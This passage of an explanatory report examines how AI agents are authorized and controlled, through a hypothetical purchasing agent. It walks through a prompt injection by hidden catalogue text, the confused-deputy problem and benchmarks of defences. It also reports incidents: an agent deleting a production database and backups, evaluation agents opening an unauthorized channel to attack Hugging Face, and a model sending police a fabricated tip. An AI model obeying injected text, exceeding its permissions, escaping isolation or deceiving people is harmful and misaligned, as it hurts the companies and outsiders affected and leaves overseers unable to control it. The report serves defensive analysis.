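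The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* is a separate project on the public services that would have to check those permissions. Its goal is for services to treat reading data, taking an action and getting a person's signature as separate permissions. The project will test one complete service process, and the results will help determine the detailed architecture. It has a budget of 1 million euros and runs until April 2028.

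On 9 July, the ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, announced a focus group on identity and trust for people and agents. The group can't issue binding standards and passes its results to other bodies. Its terms of reference exclude agent protocols, AI governance and the content of national digital IDs, but allow it to study what a delegation should contain and where systems should make and enforce decisions about trust. It scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November, with more in January and May 2027. Its work may still have influence in poorer countries, because the World Bank uses international standards when it sets procurement requirements.

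The IETF hasn't adopted the audit proposal, and the September version is still an individual draft. In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a session to form a working group. The IETF (2026) scheduled five such sessions for its July meeting, but this wasn't one of them.

| | Decided or published | Still planned |
|---|---|---|
| China | Seven guidance documents, including one on identity codes | Pilot tests, mandatory codes and audit standards |
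| Estonia | The decision to create identities for agents, and a funded project on checking their authority | The architecture, a test of one service and a working system |
| ITU | A focus group and its terms of reference | Reports that other bodies could turn into standards |
| IETF | An individual draft and a request for a session | A working group and any standard |

The World Bank advises governments not to wait for these standards. Most countries already have an ID system, a business register and rules about who may represent whom. Eichholtzer suggests that governments decide who can issue and revoke an agent's authority, then test one transaction from the first grant of authority to its withdrawal.

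## What can valid credentials not prevent?

Suppose a supplier's catalogue page contains hidden text telling visiting agents to buy 450 euros' worth of filters, and the purchasing agent's language model takes it for part of its task. This prompt injection works even though the agent's credentials are all in order:

| Check | Result for the filters |
|---|---|
| Did agent-7 send the order? | Passes, because it did |
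| Did the company sign the permission? | Passes |
| Does the permission cover the order? | Passes, because filters are spare parts and 450 euros is under the limit |
| Is the permission still valid? | Passes, because nobody has noticed a reason to cancel it |
| Is the approved model running? | Passes, because the hidden text changed what the model read, not the model |
| Is the shop on the company's list? | Fails if the company keeps a list and this shop isn't on it |
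| Did the employee sign this exact order? | Fails, unless she approves it without reading |

The identity and permission checks correctly confirm that Agent-7 sent the order and that the company allowed it to buy spare parts. But no check covers why the agent is suddenly ordering filters.

The limits still cap the company's financial loss from the page at 500 euros this week, as long as someone tracks total spending across suppliers. If the agent had logged in with the employee's password, the loss could have been as much as she can spend. A spending limit doesn't protect information, though. The agent may have read the maintenance records to find the right part, and hidden text could make it paste those records into a question to a supplier about whether a part fits. Asking costs nothing, so the spending limit wouldn't prevent the leak.

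### The confused deputy

Valid credentials can't prevent what security engineers call a confused-deputy problem, named after a case that the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a protected folder where it kept usage statistics. The same folder held the billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. It used its own permission to carry out the user's instruction, and it had no way to check whether that permission should apply to a file the user had named.

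The purchasing agent is in the same position. Whoever wrote the hidden text can't spend the company's money but can get the agent to spend it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* attributes this to models treating all text in their context as equally authoritative, whatever its source. The agent has permission to read the catalogue, but nobody has vetted the catalogue's text. According to the paper, filtering out malicious text therefore treats only the symptom, and narrowing the agent's authority without tracking untrusted text addresses only part of the cause.

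Keeping credentials away from the model doesn't solve this either. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax recommends short-lived credentials and a proxy that attaches them to the agent's requests, but says neither stops a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. He calls a proxy that attaches credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". He wants the proxy to allow only listed destinations and give each agent only the access it needs. He would also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. Under that rule, the purchasing agent could fill a cart, but something else would have to release the order.

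*ToolFence* (2026) ties permissions to the recipients in the original task. In its example, an agent has to pay Alice, but a tool returns text instructing the agent to pay Mallory and send her some data. The agent has no permission naming Mallory, so the system blocks both actions, and the agent then pays Alice.

This works well when the user knows the recipient in advance. The purchasing agent's job includes finding a supplier, so the company can't always name one on Monday. The company can and probably should restrict the agent to suppliers it already uses, but then the agent can't buy from a cheaper shop it has just found. The restriction also doesn't help if a listed supplier's page contains the hidden text.

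### Tests with and without an authorization layer

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers on controlling what agents can do to the systems around them. One of those papers tested the Open Agent Passport, which compares each tool call with a policy before the call runs. Attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time before a strict policy was in place and 0% with it.

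*APort Vault* (2026), a payment benchmark that uses the same passport, explains how to interpret such a zero. It runs the same attack against different enforcement designs and records whether the payment goes through, not whether the attack fooled the model. One level tests only the guard. The agent has no permission to pay anyone, but its instructions tell it to call the transfer tool anyway because a guard will intercept the call. The paper presents its zero as a property of a correctly configured policy with a well-specified permission, and makes no claims about stolen data or delegation between agents.

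For the purchasing agent, a zero would mean that no order broke the policy. Buying the 450 euros' worth of filters doesn't break the policy, so the agent could order them and the result would still be zero.

Companies also make mistakes in their policies. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 denylists (lists of commands that an agent must not run) collected from GitHub. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile. A denylist fails if its author forgets one dangerous command, so it is safer to list what the agent may do. But Rashidi finds that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address errors in writing the policy.

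The enforcement software can also have security flaws. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three coding agents on the target list: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only manipulated the model, so each winning entry had to cross a security boundary.

A smaller experiment shows why it is risky to rely on the model to refuse. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) gave agents a document to summarize and a tool they didn't need for the task, which could read a secret file. Agents built with four popular frameworks ignored three versions of a malicious instruction, but a fourth version led to unauthorized use of the tool. A company that had tested only the first three might have concluded that its agent was safe. The results were the same whether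 the instruction came from the user or from material the agent read. The frameworks all used the same language model, so the experiment can't separate the model's weaknesses from those of the frameworks.

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare. Many researchers use AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks with attacks added. *APort Vault* counts 629 attack cases in it, *AgentCap* (2026) uses 949 from version 1.2.2, and *ToolFence* uses 609 attack pairs. They also count success differently:

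| | How it tests | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentCap* | GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 each go through all the tasks once | One run can't show how much results vary |
| *ToolFence* | Six ways of wording an attack, on four benchmarks | A new wording may work differently |
| *aiAuthZ* (2026) | 15 models face eight scenarios five times each, and one dangerous tool call in five runs counts as an attempt | The count shows the worst case, not how often a model fails |

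The counting rule in *aiAuthZ* makes a large difference. If a model makes the dangerous call in 10% of runs, the chance of at least one call in five independent runs is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

That rule makes sense when an attacker can keep trying, but reading 41% as the risk of a single order overestimates that risk fourfold.

*AgentCap* and *ToolFence* also measure whether the agent still finishes its ordinary work, with and without an attack. This matters because a gateway that blocked every order would stop all attacks but would also prevent a company from buying the bearings it needs.

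### Leaving the task without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its task without anybody tricking it. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic instructions. None of the access control papers in the survey addresses this. Permissions are poorly suited to preventing it, because an agent that tidies up a customer's old delivery addresses while ordering bearings may be permitted to edit them.

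Such initiative can cause harm. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, came across mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the company's entire production database and the backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. PocketOS's chief executive blamed blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. The article also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident with consequences such as exposed data or financial losses. That figure doesn't separate attacks from agents' own mistakes.

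US agencies now distinguish actions an agent takes without instruction from those caused by prompt injection. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. They treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. The distinction helps find the cause, but the supplier needs the same defences because it receives an order for filters in both cases.

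### Granted, found or no credentials

By October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized actions during training or testing since July. This count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, whose own tally is over 80. About half the incidents reached an outside party.

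OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up an unauthorized communication channel, and around 700 of them joined the attack. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials, shared access information and exploited vulnerabilities.

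The agents used credentials they had found and also bypassed the access controls. If the credentials had worked only with a private key stored elsewhere, sharing them would have achieved much less. With short lifetimes, they might have expired before anyone found them. But neither measure fixes a vulnerability that lets an agent in without a valid credential. Better isolation of the test would have helped more, because it could have blocked both the channel between the agents and their route to Hugging Face.

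The Medicare incident is harder to assess. The TechRadar piece lists the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, among the systems that agents reached, but doesn't mention whether the agent used a granted login, a found one or none. The answer determines which controls would have helped:

| If the agent had | What would have mattered at the portal |
|---|---|
| A login somebody had granted it | Narrower permissions, and an identity that marks it as an agent |
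| A login it had found | Proof of possession, and a short lifetime |
| No login | Fixing whatever let it in, because there was no credential to check |

In all three cases, the organization running the agent could have blocked its connection to the portal. The October practices recommend this kind of control, with strict lists of permitted network destinations and a monitored gateway. They tell organizations to assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

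OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. If the agent used a credential, a short expiry could have ended its access before anyone noticed the breach.

Some harmful actions don't need a credential. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and it went undetected for 72 days. Police forces generally accept tips from anyone, so checking the sender's authority wouldn't have helped unless they stopped accepting anonymous or unverified tips. The TechRadar piece also reports that Anthropic's test machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model that believes it is in a simulation may treat a real organization as part of the exercise.

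The Mitiga co-founder criticizes the October practices for recommending monitoring of the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network, but not identities and tokens. Mitiga sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in this criticism, but the criticism seems right for deployed agents, which mostly act through such tokens. The supplier's log of a token's use is also harder for the agent to alter than a log on the agent's machine.

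### Approving each step or approving a plan

One remedy is to ask the employee before the agent does anything important, but Fisher and Galluzzo, writing for NIST, warn of consent fatigue. They compare it to a known attack on logins, in which an attacker who has someone's password sends approval requests to her phone until she accepts one. An attacker got into Uber this way in 2022, after a contractor rejected several requests and then accepted one.

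An agent can tire people out with approval requests without intending any harm. Suppose it asks the employee for approval 60 times a week, and she reads the first ten requests carefully and then clicks through the rest. If one request is harmful and equally likely to be any of the 60, she has a one-in-six chance of reading it carefully, and if she clicks through it, the log will still record her approval.

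People may respond to constant approval requests by turning them off. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between giving agents unrestricted access to their files and facing constant requests for approval. This choice can lead users to grant the kind of blanket permission that PocketOS gave its agent.

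A request for approval also doesn't protect users if code can run before they answer. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

Fisher and Galluzzo point to another risk in the Model Context Protocol, which lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. A redirected agent could use this feature to ask for the user's password. Requesting sensitive information this way goes against the protocol's guidance, but the user may not know that.

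Instead of approving every step, she could approve a plan. AI companies are working on "flight plans" that list an agent's intended actions in advance. For the bearings, she might approve this on Monday:

1. Read the maintenance record for machine 12.
2. Compare prices for 6205 bearings at three named suppliers.
3. Order two for at most 400 euros, delivered to the company's warehouse.

A machine outside the agent then has to compare each action with the plan. If the model checks its own compliance, hidden text that changes its task can also change how it interprets the plan.

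| | She approves each action | She approves the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | One for every action | One, plus one for each departure from the plan |
| What she can judge | The exact action, often without its context | The whole job, but not details the agent hasn't found yet |
| Hidden text asks for filters | She can refuse, if she is still reading | The machine blocks the order or asks her |
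| Hidden text makes one of the three suppliers look cheapest | She can refuse, if she checks the prices | The order goes through |
| All three suppliers are out of stock | She approves each new search | The agent stops and proposes a new plan |

The plan seems better for routine purchases, because she makes one decision while she is paying attention. It is less useful for open-ended work, where the agent either keeps asking her to approve changes or starts with a plan so vague that it allows almost anything. Fisher and Galluzzo expect plans to reduce consent fatigue but give no measurements. A sensible compromise is for her to approve the plan first and sign only exceptional orders individually.

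### NIST's ten tenets

On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). They draw on the responses to its February paper and apply to both companies' and consumers' agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them together. For the purchasing agent, they would mean roughly this:

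| What the tenets ask for | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| An accountable identity of its own, traceable to whoever launched it | Agent-7 has its own key, and its records lead back to the employee |
| Minimal, temporary and revocable access | It can buy spare parts for up to 500 euros until Friday, unless the company cancels sooner |
| Human involvement when the stakes rise | She approves an unusually expensive order |
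| Separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try | The model proposes an order, and a separate program allows or refuses it |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter | The supplier and the company keep logs outside the agent's reach |

NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", where guardrails are the instructions and filters meant to keep a model from misbehaving. Hidden text may make a model ignore an instruction, but it can't change the result when a program compares 640 with 500.

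Biometric Update uses the confused deputy as an example of a problem that several tenets must address together. Delegation shows the supplier that the agent is acting for the company. Least privilege keeps the agent from changing the delivery address or buying laptops. Separating the policy from the agent puts the rules where hidden text can't change them, and deterministic decisions mean the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. If the company leaves out least privilege, for example, the system will approve a laptop order every time, even with the other three in place.

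Even all four together would allow the 450-euro order for filters from an approved supplier, because the company's rules allow it. The company could add a rule that the agent may buy only parts listed in an open repair job. That would stop the order, but somebody would have to keep the repair list accurate and out of the agent's control.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update doesn't list the gaps, but delegation between companies is very likely one of them, since the relevant proposals are still drafts. NIST plans demonstrations for both companies and consumers, using commercially available products, before it publishes its practice guide. The consumer demonstrations will probably be harder, because a shop can't make a stranger's agent follow any of the tenets.
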